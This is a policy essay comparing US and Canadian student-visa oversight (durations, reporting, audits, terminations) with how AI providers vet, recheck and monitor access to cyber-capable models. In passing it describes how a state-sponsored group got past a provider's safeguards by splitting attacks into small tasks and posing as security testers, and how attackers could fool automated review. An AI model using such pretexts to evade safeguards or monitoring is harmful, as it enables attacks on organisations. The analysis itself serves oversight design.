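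| Tier | Defense Access, which covers incident response, malware analysis, and sorting and confirming flaws |
| Separate approval | Penetration tests and writing exploits, which need Red Team Access, and any work for other hospitals |
| Excluded in every tier | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent |
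| Unchanged | Safeguards in other fields, including biology |

The last row would matter if a hospital's virologists borrowed its security team's account. The biology classifiers would still block them, and they would need to apply to a different programme, much as a Canadian student needs a new permit to change schools.

The hospital also has to choose its subscription carefully. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval automatically applies to every user in the organisation, so a receptionist with an account would get the same relaxed safeguards as the security staff. An Enterprise plan or a developer account lets an administrator limit access to the people who need it. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant sign-in and no longer allows fixed access keys. Meeting these requirements could be a lot of work for a small IT department.

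If the team wants to test its own network by attacking it, it needs the middle tier, which requires much more paperwork. Anthropic asks an in-house team for evidence of its skill and proof of an established security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. An operator of critical infrastructure must also provide its listing in a sector registry. Many hospitals hire outside testers instead, in which case the testing firm has to apply. The top tier is for work such as testing power grids and flight systems, and Anthropic reviews applications for that tier with the US government.

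Applicants outside the United States face some added uncertainty. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only a set of American organisations could use it. The October programme includes Mythos models in every tier, but Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risks that somebody diverts the capability or compels access. It doesn't explain how it weighs these factors. Compelled access is a relevant concern for a public hospital because it answers to its government, though the risk should be easier to assess for Portugal than for a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military customers. A military hospital might face that extra caution even if it only wants to protect patient records.

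The words "its own" are the hardest to apply in practice. Hospitals buy much of their software, including patient record systems and the programs that manage infusion pumps. The hospital runs this software on its own infrastructure, but the supplier owns the code. The terms allow independent research that ends in coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the supplier privately so it can fix the flaw. That probably covers the hospital if it finds and reports a flaw in a pump system, but the hospital would be safer describing this work in its application than relying on a generous reading later.

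A written purpose can also be narrower than the technical change that comes with it. In September 2026, Anthropic approved a company called Fintable under the programme's older rules, and Fintable posted the approval email. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) limited the approval to the uses Fintable had described in its application. But Anthropic also wrote that it would stop blocking dual-use security work by default for the whole account. The classifier seems to have enforced a broad category, and Anthropic relied on monitoring and the threat of withdrawal to enforce the exact purpose.

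### What the school sees and what the provider sees

A Canadian college knows whether a student has enrolled, passed their courses or taken leave, but not whether they came to train as an engineer or to get a job. A student can meet every condition while caring only about the job. Anthropic's classifiers can check every request the hospital makes, which gives Anthropic far more information than a college has about what its students read. But Anthropic can't see what the hospital's team does with the answers.

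Suppose the team asks the model to confirm a flaw in the pump software, and the model shows how an attacker could get in. The team might test the attack on a spare server and report the flaw to the supplier, or someone on the team might use it against another hospital that runs the same software. The request and the answer are identical in both cases, so a more accurate classifier couldn't tell them apart.

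Limiting what users do with answers can also hinder defence. Anthropic at first restricted how Project Glasswing partners could share what Mythos Preview found. In May 2026 it allowed them to share information about threats with others who might be exposed (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, Reuters). If the Portuguese hospital finds a flaw in widely used pump software, other hospitals need to hear about it, even though the warning might also reach an attacker.

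Canadian officers check students' progress by asking for transcripts, because they can't observe a student's intentions. Similarly, a provider like Anthropic could occasionally ask the hospital for evidence such as records of which flaws it has fixed and which it has reported to suppliers. An honest team would already have most of these records. A team could still fix ten flaws and misuse the eleventh, but it would have to do some real defensive work to keep its access.

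## Time limits, renewal and re-checking

A provider that wants to see the hospital's records can leave the permission open and ask for them only when something looks wrong, or it can set an end date and ask for them before renewing. The United States uses the first method for foreign students, and in 2026 its government tried to switch to the second.

### Staying while compliant

An F-1 student's Form I-20 gives an expected end date for the programme, but under duration of status that date is easy to move. If the engineering student falls ill and needs an extra term, a school official can extend the programme in SEVIS without a decision by any government officer, according to the Presidents' Alliance on Higher Education and Immigration's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit by college groups and unions against the government's new rule. The official can also transfer the student's record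 to another certified school, for instance for a second degree.

The United States admitted foreign students for fixed periods until 1979. According to the complaint, it stopped because the government couldn't keep up with extension requests, at a time when the country had fewer than 225,000 foreign students and exchange visitors. It now has about ten times as many.

The two designs differ most in what happens when no one takes any action. Under duration of status, a student who follows the rules can stay lawfully without filing any forms, and one who breaks them may go unnoticed until the school reports it. Under a fixed period, a student who breaks the rules eventually has to leave or face an officer, but an honest student can lose their status by missing a deadline.

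### The four-year rule

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its rule on 17 July 2026, to take effect on 15 September. The rule would have let students stay until the end date on their I-20, up to four years, plus 30 days to leave the country instead of 60. Language students would have had at most 24 months. The rule would also have barred graduate students from changing programmes, and stopped anyone who had finished one degree from starting another at the same or a lower level.

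According to the University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission Rule* (2026), a student who needed more time would first have had to have the school official review the request and issue a new I-20. Before their date passed, the student would then have had to apply to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which handles applications from people already in the country. USCIS would make the final decision. The application cost at least $420 and required fingerprints and possibly an interview.

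Faegre Drinker's *DHS Final Rule Ending Duration of Status Effective September 15, 2026* (2026) points out that the four-year limit applied to each admission, not to a student's total stay. Besides filing for an extension, a student could get a new end date by leaving the country and coming back. In principle, a doctoral student who flew home every summer might never have needed to file, while a classmate who couldn't afford the flight would have had to.

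Missing the date would have been much more serious than it is now. Mintz's *DHS Issues Final Rule Creating Fixed Period of Admission* (2026) explains that a student admitted for duration of status generally doesn't build up "unlawful presence" until an official or an immigration judge finds that they have violated that status. Under the rule, unlawful presence would have begun as soon as the date passed, unless the student had applied for an extension in time. More than 180 days of unlawful presence can bar a person from returning to the US for three years, and more than a year can bar them for ten.

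DHS gave existing students more lenient terms. They could have stayed until the end date on their I-20 or 14 November 2030, whichever came first, and would have kept their 60 days to leave unless they travelled abroad and re-entered. A doctoral student already two years into a six-year programme could therefore have finished without an extension, but a student who arrived the day after the rule took effect would have had to apply for an extension partway through.

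### Why DHS wanted fixed dates

The Department of Homeland Security's press release *Trump Administration Issues Final Rule to End Foreign Student Visa Abuse* (2026) called duration of status a "loophole" that let people stay indefinitely without routine oversight. DHS wanted an officer to check each student directly at set times. This has some appeal, because SEVIS contains only what schools report, and a school can lie, as Tri-Valley University did.

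DHS's evidence was weaker than its general argument. It found more than 2,100 people who first entered as F-1 students between 2000 and 2010 and were still in active student status in April 2025, and it described one who had been enrolling in schools for 35 years. The plaintiffs replied that 2,100 was about 0.1% of the 1.6 million active records and that DHS hadn't shown that any of them had committed fraud. DHS also counted 77,000 students who had spent more than ten years in student status since 2003, but a bachelor's degree followed by a doctorate can easily take that long. Since DHS found the long-staying students by searching SEVIS, it could presumably have investigated them without giving everyone else an end date.

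The main national security example was a Russian agent who entered a US graduate programme under a false Brazilian identity. He stayed from 2018 to 2020, so a four-year limit would not have brought him before an officer. The weakness is general, because a student on a two-year master's programme would finish before any extra check, whether or not their school was honest.

The cost was much easier to show than the benefits, which DHS described only in words. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a report to Congress by the government's audit office, gives DHS's estimate of about $443 million a year, of which some $120 million would have fallen on people and organisations in the United States. DHS declined to estimate how many students would stay away, although in one survey 49% of current foreign students said they wouldn't have enrolled under a fixed period. DHS answered that people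 don't always do what they say in surveys. That is true, and one of the plaintiffs was among the survey's sponsors, but DHS should have used a figure lower than 49% rather than leave the effect out of its calculation.

Doctoral students would have been hit hardest, because a typical doctorate takes six or seven years. Most would have needed an extension, and an immigration officer, not a professor, would have judged whether they had a "compelling academic reason" for it.

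DHS proposed a similar rule in 2020 but did not finalise it before President Trump's first term ended, according to the National Foundation for American Policy's *An Analysis of the DHS Overstay Reports* (2025).

### What the court decided

Judge F. Dennis Saylor of the federal district court in Massachusetts postponed the rule on 14 September 2026, the day before it was due to take effect. Balls and Strikes' *Federal Judge Baffled, Annoyed By Trump’s Lazy Crackdown On International Students* (2026), an openly hostile commentary on the rule, quotes him calling the government's argument "exceptionally weak". The government appealed. On 13 November the appeals court put the appeal on hold to let Saylor finish, and three days later he vacated the whole rule.

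He found that the rule was arbitrary and that DHS had no power to make it. He concluded that Congress had not given DHS "such broad and open-ended authority to undermine the F-1 visa program" (quoted in Gibson, *Judge Vacates Trump Administration Limit on International Student Visas*, 2026). Duration of status therefore never stopped applying. As of 18 November, it was not known whether DHS would appeal against the final judgment (The Dispute Index, *DHS duration of status rule vacated*, 2026).

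The ruling concerns what one statute allows and how well one department explained its reasoning, not whether fixed periods are a bad idea in general. Congress could still write an end date into the law.

### How many students overstay

DHS also relied on figures for students who overstay. The latest are in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Entry/Exit Overstay Report* (2025), which covers people whose permission ended in fiscal 2024. Of 1,412,627 students and exchange visitors due to finish, the agency classed 2.45% (roughly 34,600 people) as suspected overstays still in the country. The figure excludes Canadians and Mexicans.

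"Suspected" means that the agency found no record that the person had left, extended their stay or changed their status, though some people in this group probably had.

The National Foundation for American Policy treats the official rate as an upper bound and gives two reasons why it tends to be too high for students in particular. SEVIS tracks documents rather than people, so a student who changes schools may get a new record while the old one still produces an expected departure date. The agency also takes its count on 30 September. A student who graduates in May or June has until July or August to leave, which leaves only a few weeks to update the databases before the count.

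Later counts support this. The suspected overstay rate for students and exchange visitors in fiscal 2018 fell from 2.11% to 0.84% over twelve months, and a more recent rate fell from 3.5% to 2.03% over fifteen. If the 2024 figure falls in the same proportions, it will end up between about 1% and 1.4%. Some of that fall comes from people who overstayed and then left, rather than from corrected errors.

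DHS replied that these adjustments are a known feature of its method, but that doesn't answer the complaint that the department used the unadjusted figure to justify a rule. The plaintiffs also overstated their case, arguing that the true rate is about half the official one because slightly more than half of 628,799 reported overstays had left. That total appears to date from fiscal 2016 and to cover visitors of every kind, so it is weak evidence about students in 2024.

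The Center for Immigration Studies' *Analyzing the New Visa Overstay Report* makes the opposite criticism, that DHS understates the overstay rate by counting trips instead of people. A business traveller who enters and leaves properly ten times a year makes the rate look lower. This probably matters less for students, since DHS describes its student total as people due to complete a programme.

Even the official overstay rate would only weakly support the rule. An end date makes an overstay easier to identify and punish, but someone who has decided to stay illegally can ignore that date as easily as they can ignore the end of their studies.

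### Canada's fixed dates

Canada gives every study permit an expiry date and has had much less trouble with this than the United States. One reason is that the permit is long enough. A university that objected to the American rule told DHS that Canada, Britain and Australia let students stay for the full length of their course. If a student finishes early, the Canadian permit ends 90 days after they complete the programme instead of running to its expiry date.

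Canada keeps study permits short where it is less sure what will happen next. Since February 2026, it has issued shorter permits for preparatory courses, such as a language course that a student must pass before starting a degree. The student has to go back to the government before starting the main programme, when there is something new to check.

Renewal is also less risky for the student than it would have been under the American rule, because a Canadian officer can't refuse a student who applies in time and still qualifies. While the application is pending, the student keeps their status and can continue to study on the same terms, so a slow decision may cause months of worry but doesn't force them to drop out.

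These protections would be worth copying for AI, because a provider's delays can hurt its users too. The hospital's security team could be responding to an attack when its approval runs out.

### Expiring keys and repeated checks

Companies already make some credentials expire. The user's software gets a temporary key instead of a permanent password, and has to prove its identity again to get the next one. A key might last a week, which is the limit in Anthropic's middle cyber tier. If a thief is equally likely to steal it at any time before it expires, they can use it for three and a half days on average. For a key that lasts an hour, the average is 30 minutes.

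Making access keys expire quickly protects against a stolen key but doesn't check the user again. Software can keep renewing a security engineer's key every hour for years after the engineer has moved to another employer. A thief who controls the engineer's computer can also collect the new keys.

Revalidation means checking whether the reasons for the approval still hold. For the hospital, a provider could check that the security team has the same members, that the sponsor still accepts responsibility, and that the work still matches the application. Some of these facts can change at any time, so it makes sense to require a new check when they do, as Britain does when a foreign researcher gets a new supervisor. A periodic check then catches changes that nobody reported.

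How often to repeat the check depends on what it costs and how much harm it could prevent. Suppose a check costs *c*, and a share *λ* of accounts goes bad each year, perhaps because someone sells a login. Suppose also that a bad account does damage *D* a year until the next check finds it. If the provider checks every *T* years, a bad account survives for *T*/2 years on average, so the yearly cost per account is

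*c*/*T* + *λDT*/2.

This is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/(*λD*)).

If a check costs $100, 2% of accounts go bad each year, and each bad account does $10,000 of damage a year until it is caught, the best interval between checks is one year. If the damage were a hundred times greater, the best interval would be about five weeks, or a tenth as long, because it shrinks with the square root of the damage. These numbers are invented, and real checks miss some bad accounts. Still, a far more dangerous tier needs more frequent checks, though not in proportion to the danger.

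The American experience of 1979 suggests that re-checking could create a heavy workload. If 200,000 organisations each needed an hour of a reviewer's time once a year, a provider would need about 110 full-time reviewers, and quarterly checks would take about 440. Automated checks could handle most renewals, with people reviewing only the ones that fail. During a delay, a provider could follow Canada and leave the user's access in place. For the most dangerous tier, moving the user to a lower tier might be wiser, since a malicious customer could otherwise gain weeks of use just by filing a renewal.

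Some programmes, including most of the academic schemes that Lavinda studied, have not stated how long access lasts. A researcher on one of these schemes has something like duration of status, but without published rules on what ends it.

### When the model gets old before the permission does

All of this assumes that the user is more likely to change than the thing they have access to. That is mostly true for a student, because a bachelor's degree in engineering means about the same thing after four years as it did at the start. But a public hospital doesn't change much in a year, while the position of the model it uses relative to the frontier can change a great deal.

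Suppose a provider restricts a model on the day it comes out, and suppose open-weight models match it *L* months later. From then on, a person the provider refused can get a similar tool elsewhere, if they are willing to switch. If the permission to use the restricted model lasts *T* months, the restriction matters for only this share of the term:

min(*L*, *T*)/*T*.

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models came from Chinese laboratories and were some months behind the frontier. Six months is a reasonable working figure, but the lag may well be different for hacking than for biology, and November's rule on chips for Chinese companies could lengthen it. The table gives the share for several lags.

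| Length of permission | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 months | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 4 years | 6% | 12.5% | 25% |

With a six-month lag, one-year and four-year permissions both give six months of protection. But under a four-year permission, the provider and its customers could spend another three and a half years on checks and renewals for a tool that people can get without them.

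The share is even lower if the user gets permission some time after the model's release. A hospital that gets a 12-month permission three months after release has only three months, a quarter of the term, before open-weight models catch up.

The formula assumes that the permission covers one model. A provider could instead promise access to its best current model, and then open-weight models might never catch up. But the hospital would soon have a much more powerful model than the one the provider had in mind when it approved the application.

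METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has measured how fast this happens. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), published in November, it reports on models' "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR now finds that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Over *T* months it therefore grows by a factor of

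2<sup>*T*/3.6</sup>.

At that rate, the length of tasks that models can do grows about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. If the trend holds, a hospital whose one-year permission covers new models would end the year with a model that can do tasks about ten times as long as its first model could. An open-weight model six months behind the frontier would manage tasks about a third as long as the frontier model could.

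METR's tasks are largely software tasks, so the figures are of very little use for judging risks in biology. They are more relevant to cyber tools, because breaking into a well-defended network usually takes many steps, and a model that loses track of its task after an hour is a poor substitute for a skilled attacker. Even so, a model that can work ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous.

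A provider should therefore review its tiers much more often than it rechecks its customers. It might recheck the hospital once a year but regrade its models at every major release and every three months, in which time the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8. OpenAI already does part of this, since even organisations with its highest level of access need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

Regrading also has to loosen restrictions that are no longer needed. Anthropic did this in effect when it let everyone use its public model to look for software flaws, which its classifiers had often blocked. Companies have less reason to loosen restrictions than to tighten them, since nobody blames them for keeping one that has stopped being useful. One remedy is to put an end date on the restriction itself, so that it expires unless the provider can show that it still keeps something out of reach.

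That would be a sensible default for most cyber tools, because needless limits slow down defenders. It would be riskier for help with making a pathogen. An open-weight model that gives such help is a new danger, and a provider shouldn't treat it as permission to offer the same help more conveniently.

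## The duty to report on students and users

A check at renewal may reveal only many months later that a student dropped out or that a hospital's security engineer moved to another job. Until then, governments rely mostly on reports from schools, while AI companies rely mostly on their own logs of what users type.

### What American schools enter in SEVIS

American schools report some events as they happen and others every term. NAFSA's *8 CFR 214.3*, which reproduces the federal regulation for university staff who work with foreign students, gives these deadlines.

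| What the school reports | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Whether each student enrolled, failed to enrol or dropped below a full course load without permission, and each enrolled student's address | Every term, within 30 days of the deadline for registering for classes |
| A student who breaks the terms of their status, doesn't complete the programme or graduates early | 21 days |
| A new legal name or US address | 21 days |
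| Discipline that follows a criminal conviction | 21 days |
| Answers to a government request about one student | 3 working days |
| Answers to a government request about a class of students | 10 working days |

If the student is in custody, the school must answer on the same day. The school also keeps a much fuller file, with every course and grade, and hands it over when the government asks.

Students have to keep the school informed too. Stony Brook University tells its F-1 students to report a new address within 10 days, and to report changes in their name, funding or immigration status. The school then has 21 days to pass on the new address, so the government's record of where a student lives can be a month out of date even if both meet their deadlines.

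*SEVIS Reporting Requirements for Designated School Officials*, a guide from about 2013, warns that SEVIS automatically terminates the record of any continuing student whom the school fails to register for the new term, and lists the reason as "Failure to Enroll". This makes it hard for a dropout to go unnoticed, but a student's record can also be terminated because a member of staff forgot to update it.

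The government has been more careful with graduates in practical training, who must report their employer. According to NAFSA, in 2018 the government was still assessing automatic termination for graduates who exceeded the limit on unemployment, and left it switched off in the meantime. Later it sent letters to graduates who had gone more than 90 days without reporting an employer, giving them 15 days to update their records before losing status, according to BUILA's *US scrutiny turns on OPT*.

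Schools know much less about these graduates than about students on campus. In March 2026, SEVP's *STEM OPT Employer Fraud* (2026) reminded school officials to watch for fraudulent employers, especially staffing agencies and IT consultancies. A university official can check that a form names an employer, but will rarely know whether the graduate does any work there.

### Canada's twice-yearly reports

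Canada asks schools for less information, and less often. Twice a year IRCC sends each college and university a list of the students whose permits are linked to it, and the school has 60 days to choose a status for each student. According to IRCC's *Reviewing student enrolment status reporting by DLIs*, the reporting periods run from 1 March to 30 April and from 1 November to 30 December. Seven of the eleven possible statuses count in the student's favour, including part-time study and authorised leave. The other four are academic suspension, no longer enrolled, no-show, and unknown. If IRCC asks for corrections, the school has 10 days to send them.

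The PIE News' *Reporting international student no shows in the big four* describes Canada's rules as the least strict of the four main destinations, even after reporting became compulsory in November 2024. A student who drops out the day after their Canadian school files its report in early March might not appear in another until the end of December. British universities must report a no-show within 10 days of finding out, and Australian ones within 31 days.

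IRCC treats an unfavourable status only as a sign that something may be wrong. Before finding a student in breach, an officer should send a letter setting out the concerns and give the student a chance to answer, for example with a transcript. This protects students from their schools' mistakes, but each unfavourable status then takes some of an officer's time.

### The Auditor General's findings

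In a March 2026 report, *International Student Program reforms controlled growth, fell short on improving integrity*, Canada's Auditor General, Karen Hogan, found that schools had flagged 153,324 students as possibly non-compliant in their reports for 2023 and 2024. IRCC had funding to investigate 2,000 cases a year and opened 4,057 investigations, or 2.6% of the total. At 2,000 a year, investigating all the flagged students would take about 77 years.

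| Result of the investigation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Student confirmed to be studying | 1,401 |
| Student did not reply | 1,654 |
| Student confirmed to be non-compliant | 50 |
| IRCC cancelled the investigation | 915 |
| Still in progress | 37 |

IRCC often cancelled a case because the student had applied for another permit, and the officer handling that application could ask about the breach instead. About 40% of cases went unresolved because the student never replied. IRCC made two inquiries but "took limited action" beyond contacting the student, according to the audit (quoted in CP24's *Auditor general report finds reforms to international student program fell short*, 2026). An honest student would send a transcript and clear their name, but one who had quit to work full time could ignore both messages and probably hear no more about it.

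The 50 confirmed breaches are about 3% of the students who replied. That rate can't be applied to the students who didn't reply, since those with something to hide had more reason not to answer. Some of the students who didn't reply may also have already left Canada.

IRCC argued that the headline number was misleading. In remarks prepared for a parliamentary hearing in April, which appear in Canada Border Services Agency's *Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration* (2026), it said that 78% of the flagged students were compliant because they had changed schools, moved to another immigration status or sought asylum. The point about changing schools is a good one, because until November 2024 students could move without a new permit, and if they didn't tell IRCC, their old school was likely to report them as missing. Counting the rest of the 78% as compliant is more generous, because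 it would include someone who abandoned their course and later claimed asylum.

IRCC presumed that the other 22%, about 33,600 people, had left the country, but conceded that some might have overstayed. Even if IRCC is right about everyone else, this group is eight times as large as the number of people it investigated.

### Checking the acceptance letters

The new system for checking acceptance letters worked much better than the investigations. It handled 841,403 applications between December 2023 and September 2025 and confirmed 94.1% of the letters as genuine. It flagged 12,131 for possible fraud, and schools had cancelled another 8,666. IRCC staff dealt with the remaining 28,800 or so by hand, because the school hadn't answered or there had been a technical problem. The auditors didn't examine the results of these manual checks, which were recorded only in each applicant's file.

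Officers did not always follow procedure after the system flagged a letter. The auditors looked at 51 applications with suspected fraud, and in about a quarter of them officers had either approved the application without looking into the suspicion or left no warning on the file, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration's *Evidence* (2026). Hogan told the committee that these lapses matter because later applications often get "a light touch", on the assumption that someone was rigorous at the start.

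IRCC's own investigations found that a separate group of 800 people had obtained study permits between 2018 and 2023 with fraudulent documents or false information. Most had claimed to have attended institutions abroad that didn't exist or that sold qualifications. IRCC put no alert on their files. Of the 800, 625 later applied for an extension, another temporary permit or permanent residence, and officers approved 456 of them, including 105 for permanent residence. Ted Gallivan, who had become IRCC's deputy minister four weeks before the hearing, told MPs that staff had given no reasonable explanation.

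The auditors also found 39,500 students whose permits had expired in 2024 and who had no other status. With the border agency's help, they could confirm that only about 40% had left. The true share is probably higher, because the agency's system automatically matches only about 91% of entry and exit records, and someone who left can look like an overstayer until a clerk matches their records.

### Reports that nobody reads

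More reporting wouldn't have fixed much of this. When reporting was still voluntary in spring 2023, 661 of 709 schools responded to the request, according to IRCC's *International Student Compliance Regime* (2024). Reporting then became compulsory, but the funding covers 2,000 investigations a year throughout 2023–2028, as Moving2Canada (2026) reported. IRCC also didn't always use its new power over schools. In 2025, 50 schools with a total of 10,000 students failed to report, and The PIE News noted that none faced consequences.

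If schools flag *F* students a year and officers can investigate *R*, the share investigated is at most

*R*/*F*.

For Canada, this share was roughly 2,000 of 76,700, or 2.6%. A government can raise the share by hiring more investigators or by removing false alarms before investigators see them. If IRCC's 78% is right, matching the flagged names against its own records of transfers and new permits would have raised the share to about 12% without more funding.

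The House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration's *Canada's Immigration System* went further, calling on IRCC to investigate every alleged case and report the results quarterly. Gallivan preferred to sort the cases by risk and then pursue all the real fraud, and argued that the number of high-risk cases should determine the budget instead of the reverse. Sorting first seems better, because investigating students who merely changed colleges leaves officers less time for students who bought degrees. IRCC promised to carry out all the audit's recommendations by the end of 2026.

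### What an AI provider keeps

A provider of hosted access can see what users are doing without reports from a school, because every request passes through its computers. It can log each request's account, time, model, prompt, answer and safety classifier scores.

Companies keep these records for different periods. Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI stored most API customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. If Anthropic's classifiers flagged a conversation, its policies that year allowed it to keep the conversation for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Consumers who let Anthropic train on their chats agreed to let it keep them for five years. Anthropic's retention period for Fable 5 was 30 days, as described earlier.

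The storage period also limits how long reviewers have to examine a case. In 2026, IRCC could still review cases from 2023, but a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days loses the evidence if its reviewers fall more than a month behind. The provider could keep flagged conversations for longer, but that would not preserve the ones its classifier failed to flag.

Some business customers negotiate "zero data retention", under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers once it has replied. Classifiers can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, and under Anthropic's 2025 version of this arrangement, the company could keep the classifiers' results. But a human reviewer can't read the conversations later. Suppose someone at the Portuguese hospital spends three weeks asking innocent-looking questions about infusion pumps, and the answers together describe an attack. A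 reviewer might see the pattern if they had the log, but they would have at most a series of low danger scores.

One compromise would follow the American school rules. SEVIS holds a limited set of facts about each student, while the school keeps the transcripts and produces them within three working days of a request. The hospital could likewise store its own prompts and hand over the relevant ones if a classifier flagged a problem. The provider could keep a cryptographic hash of each prompt, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if someone alters the text. A dishonest customer could still delete its copy or refuse to share it, so the provider would need the power to suspend access until the customer cooperated. Laboratories that log their own staff's prompts under a technology control plan can get the records more easily, because the employer already holds them.

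### What companies tell governments

Nothing like SEVIS exists for AI users. American law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The California duty covers events such as a theft of weights that leads to death or injury, but it doesn't require developers to list users who broke the rules.

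For most other misuse, the company decides whether to tell anyone. Anthropic periodically publishes threat reports on cases it has found. A report in August 2025 described a criminal who used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. The attackers had divided the work into small tasks and pretended to be testers at a security company. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

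These reports help defenders learn what attackers are trying. They are less useful for judging Anthropic's monitoring, because the company chooses the cases. Anthropic has also published how many accounts it bans, but that count doesn't show how many alarms its staff never investigated. Hogan could calculate the 2.6% figure for IRCC because her auditors could examine the department's data.

In June 2026, Anthropic promised to tell officials promptly about serious bypasses of its safeguards. This is more like a college reporting a broken lock than reporting an absent student. Such reports barely affect users' privacy, and one bypass can matter more than many suspicious accounts because anyone who learns it can use it. But "promptly" is harder to audit than the 21-day deadline for colleges.

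Deciding when to report a person is much harder. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user over conversations about gun violence but judged the threat not imminent enough to tell the police. In February 2026 that user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A lower threshold might have led OpenAI to report the user, but it would also lead to reports on many people who were writing fiction or briefly upset, and the police, like IRCC, would have more reports than they could follow up.

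### Verifying cloud customers

A foreign user who doesn't want a provider to log their prompts can rent computers and run an open-weight model on them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

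The proposal rested on two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first, on identity checks, in January 2021. President Biden signed the second, which added the training reports, in 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Comments on the proposal closed in April 2024, but the department didn't issue a final rule in the next year and a half. FDD Action was still asking Congress in 2026 to make verification compulsory, which suggests the duty has never taken effect.

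The November 2026 rule on chip exports partly serves the same goal, because a data centre operator may need to find out who owns its largest customers. A small customer using a false name could still go unnoticed. Verification also shows only who rented the machine, so investigators would need other evidence of what the customer did.

### The cost to privacy and the case for automated review

A Canadian school reports one of eleven statuses for each student, but a log of the hospital's prompts could contain patient details, private worries and flaws that the security team hasn't fixed yet. Although the log is meant to catch misuse, a thief could use it to find where to attack, which is a strong reason to keep as little as possible.

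Students also have some legal protection that AI users lack. American schools normally need consent to share a student's records. NAFSA points out that Congress waived this requirement for immigration reporting, but only for the information that schools must report. No similar limit applies to prompt logs. In May 2025 a court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. Later that year it ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The preservation order exempted customers with zero data retention, whose chats OpenAI doesn't store and so couldn't hand over.

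Automated review is the obvious answer to the shortage of reviewers. If classifiers flagged 10,000 conversations a day and a person needed ten minutes for each, the provider would need about 210 reviewers. If a second AI system could settle 95% of the flags, ten or eleven people could handle the rest, and far fewer strangers would read users' conversations. Software can also find patterns across accounts that a person would miss. In 2024 Anthropic described a tool called Clio, which groups conversations by topic after removing private details. Clio helped find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

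The savings depend on how good the second system is at closing cases. If it wrongly closes a tenth of the dangerous ones, no person will see those. It may also make the same mistakes as the first classifier, especially if both come from the same underlying model, and an attacker can write prompts to fool it. The privacy gain is partial, because a user who knows that software reads everything may still avoid asking about an illness or a legal problem, and a person will still read any conversation the software flags.

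SEVIS can end a student's record because of a school's omission, which is a reason for caution about letting software act on what it finds. An AI provider would do better to have automated review clear the harmless flags and rank the others, and leave the serious ones to people. It should also set the classifiers' threshold according to how many flags its staff can read. If it lowered the threshold enough to double the flags and hired no one, the share that people can read would halve.

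## Withdrawing permission and appealing

A reviewer who finds a serious violation still has to decide how much access to remove and whether to warn the user first. Governments make the same decisions about students. In spring 2025 the US government terminated thousands of students' SEVIS records because of a database match, then restored them within weeks as judges around the country ruled against it.

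### How a student loses permission

If the engineering student stops attending classes in the United States, the school or ICE can mark their SEVIS record as terminated. The student then loses permission to work and must either leave immediately, without the extra days a graduate gets, or apply to USCIS for reinstatement. USCIS normally expects the application within five months, and the student usually has to show that the violation was beyond their control. The student can't appeal if USCIS refuses.

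The State Department can separately revoke the visa. BUILA's *Trump administration has revoked 8,000 student visas* quotes a spokesperson saying the department does this "any time there is an indication of a potential ineligibility", which is a low threshold. A student whose visa is revoked can in principle finish the degree, but needs a new visa to return from a trip abroad. Revocation is also a legal ground for deportation, which the student can contest before an immigration judge.

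In Canada, a study permit lapses automatically on the day a student leaves the school named on it without finishing. For other suspected breaches, the officer should write to the student before deciding, as described earlier. IRCC reminds officers that the Federal Court may review their decisions and will look at whether they acted fairly. A student in breach can also get an exclusion order, which normally keeps them out of Canada for a year. Someone who has lost status can generally apply within 90 days to have it restored.

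| Step | Who decides | Notice or hearing beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Termination of a SEVIS record | School or ICE | ICE gave none in the 2025 cases |
| Revocation of a US visa | State Department | No hearing |
| Removal from the United States | Usually an immigration judge | Written notice and a hearing |
| Canadian permit lapses when the student leaves the school | Nobody | None |
| Finding that a student broke a Canadian permit's conditions | Immigration officer | A letter and a chance to reply |

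In the United States, the student gets the most protection at the removal stage. By then they may already have lost their job and their place on the course.

### The 2025 terminations

In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security had a team of 10 to 20 people check 1.3 million foreign students against a police database, the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), Bloomberg Tax reported. The search produced about 16,000 matches. According to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*, about 6,400 remained after staff discarded the false ones, so about six in ten of the original matches were wrong.

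Even a correct match didn't show that a student had broken a condition of their stay, because the NCIC also covers missing people, crime victims who dealt with the police, and people whom prosecutors never charged. The State Department nevertheless revoked about 3,000 visas. It sent back the names of those students, along with others whose visas had already expired, and directed Homeland Security to terminate their SEVIS records.

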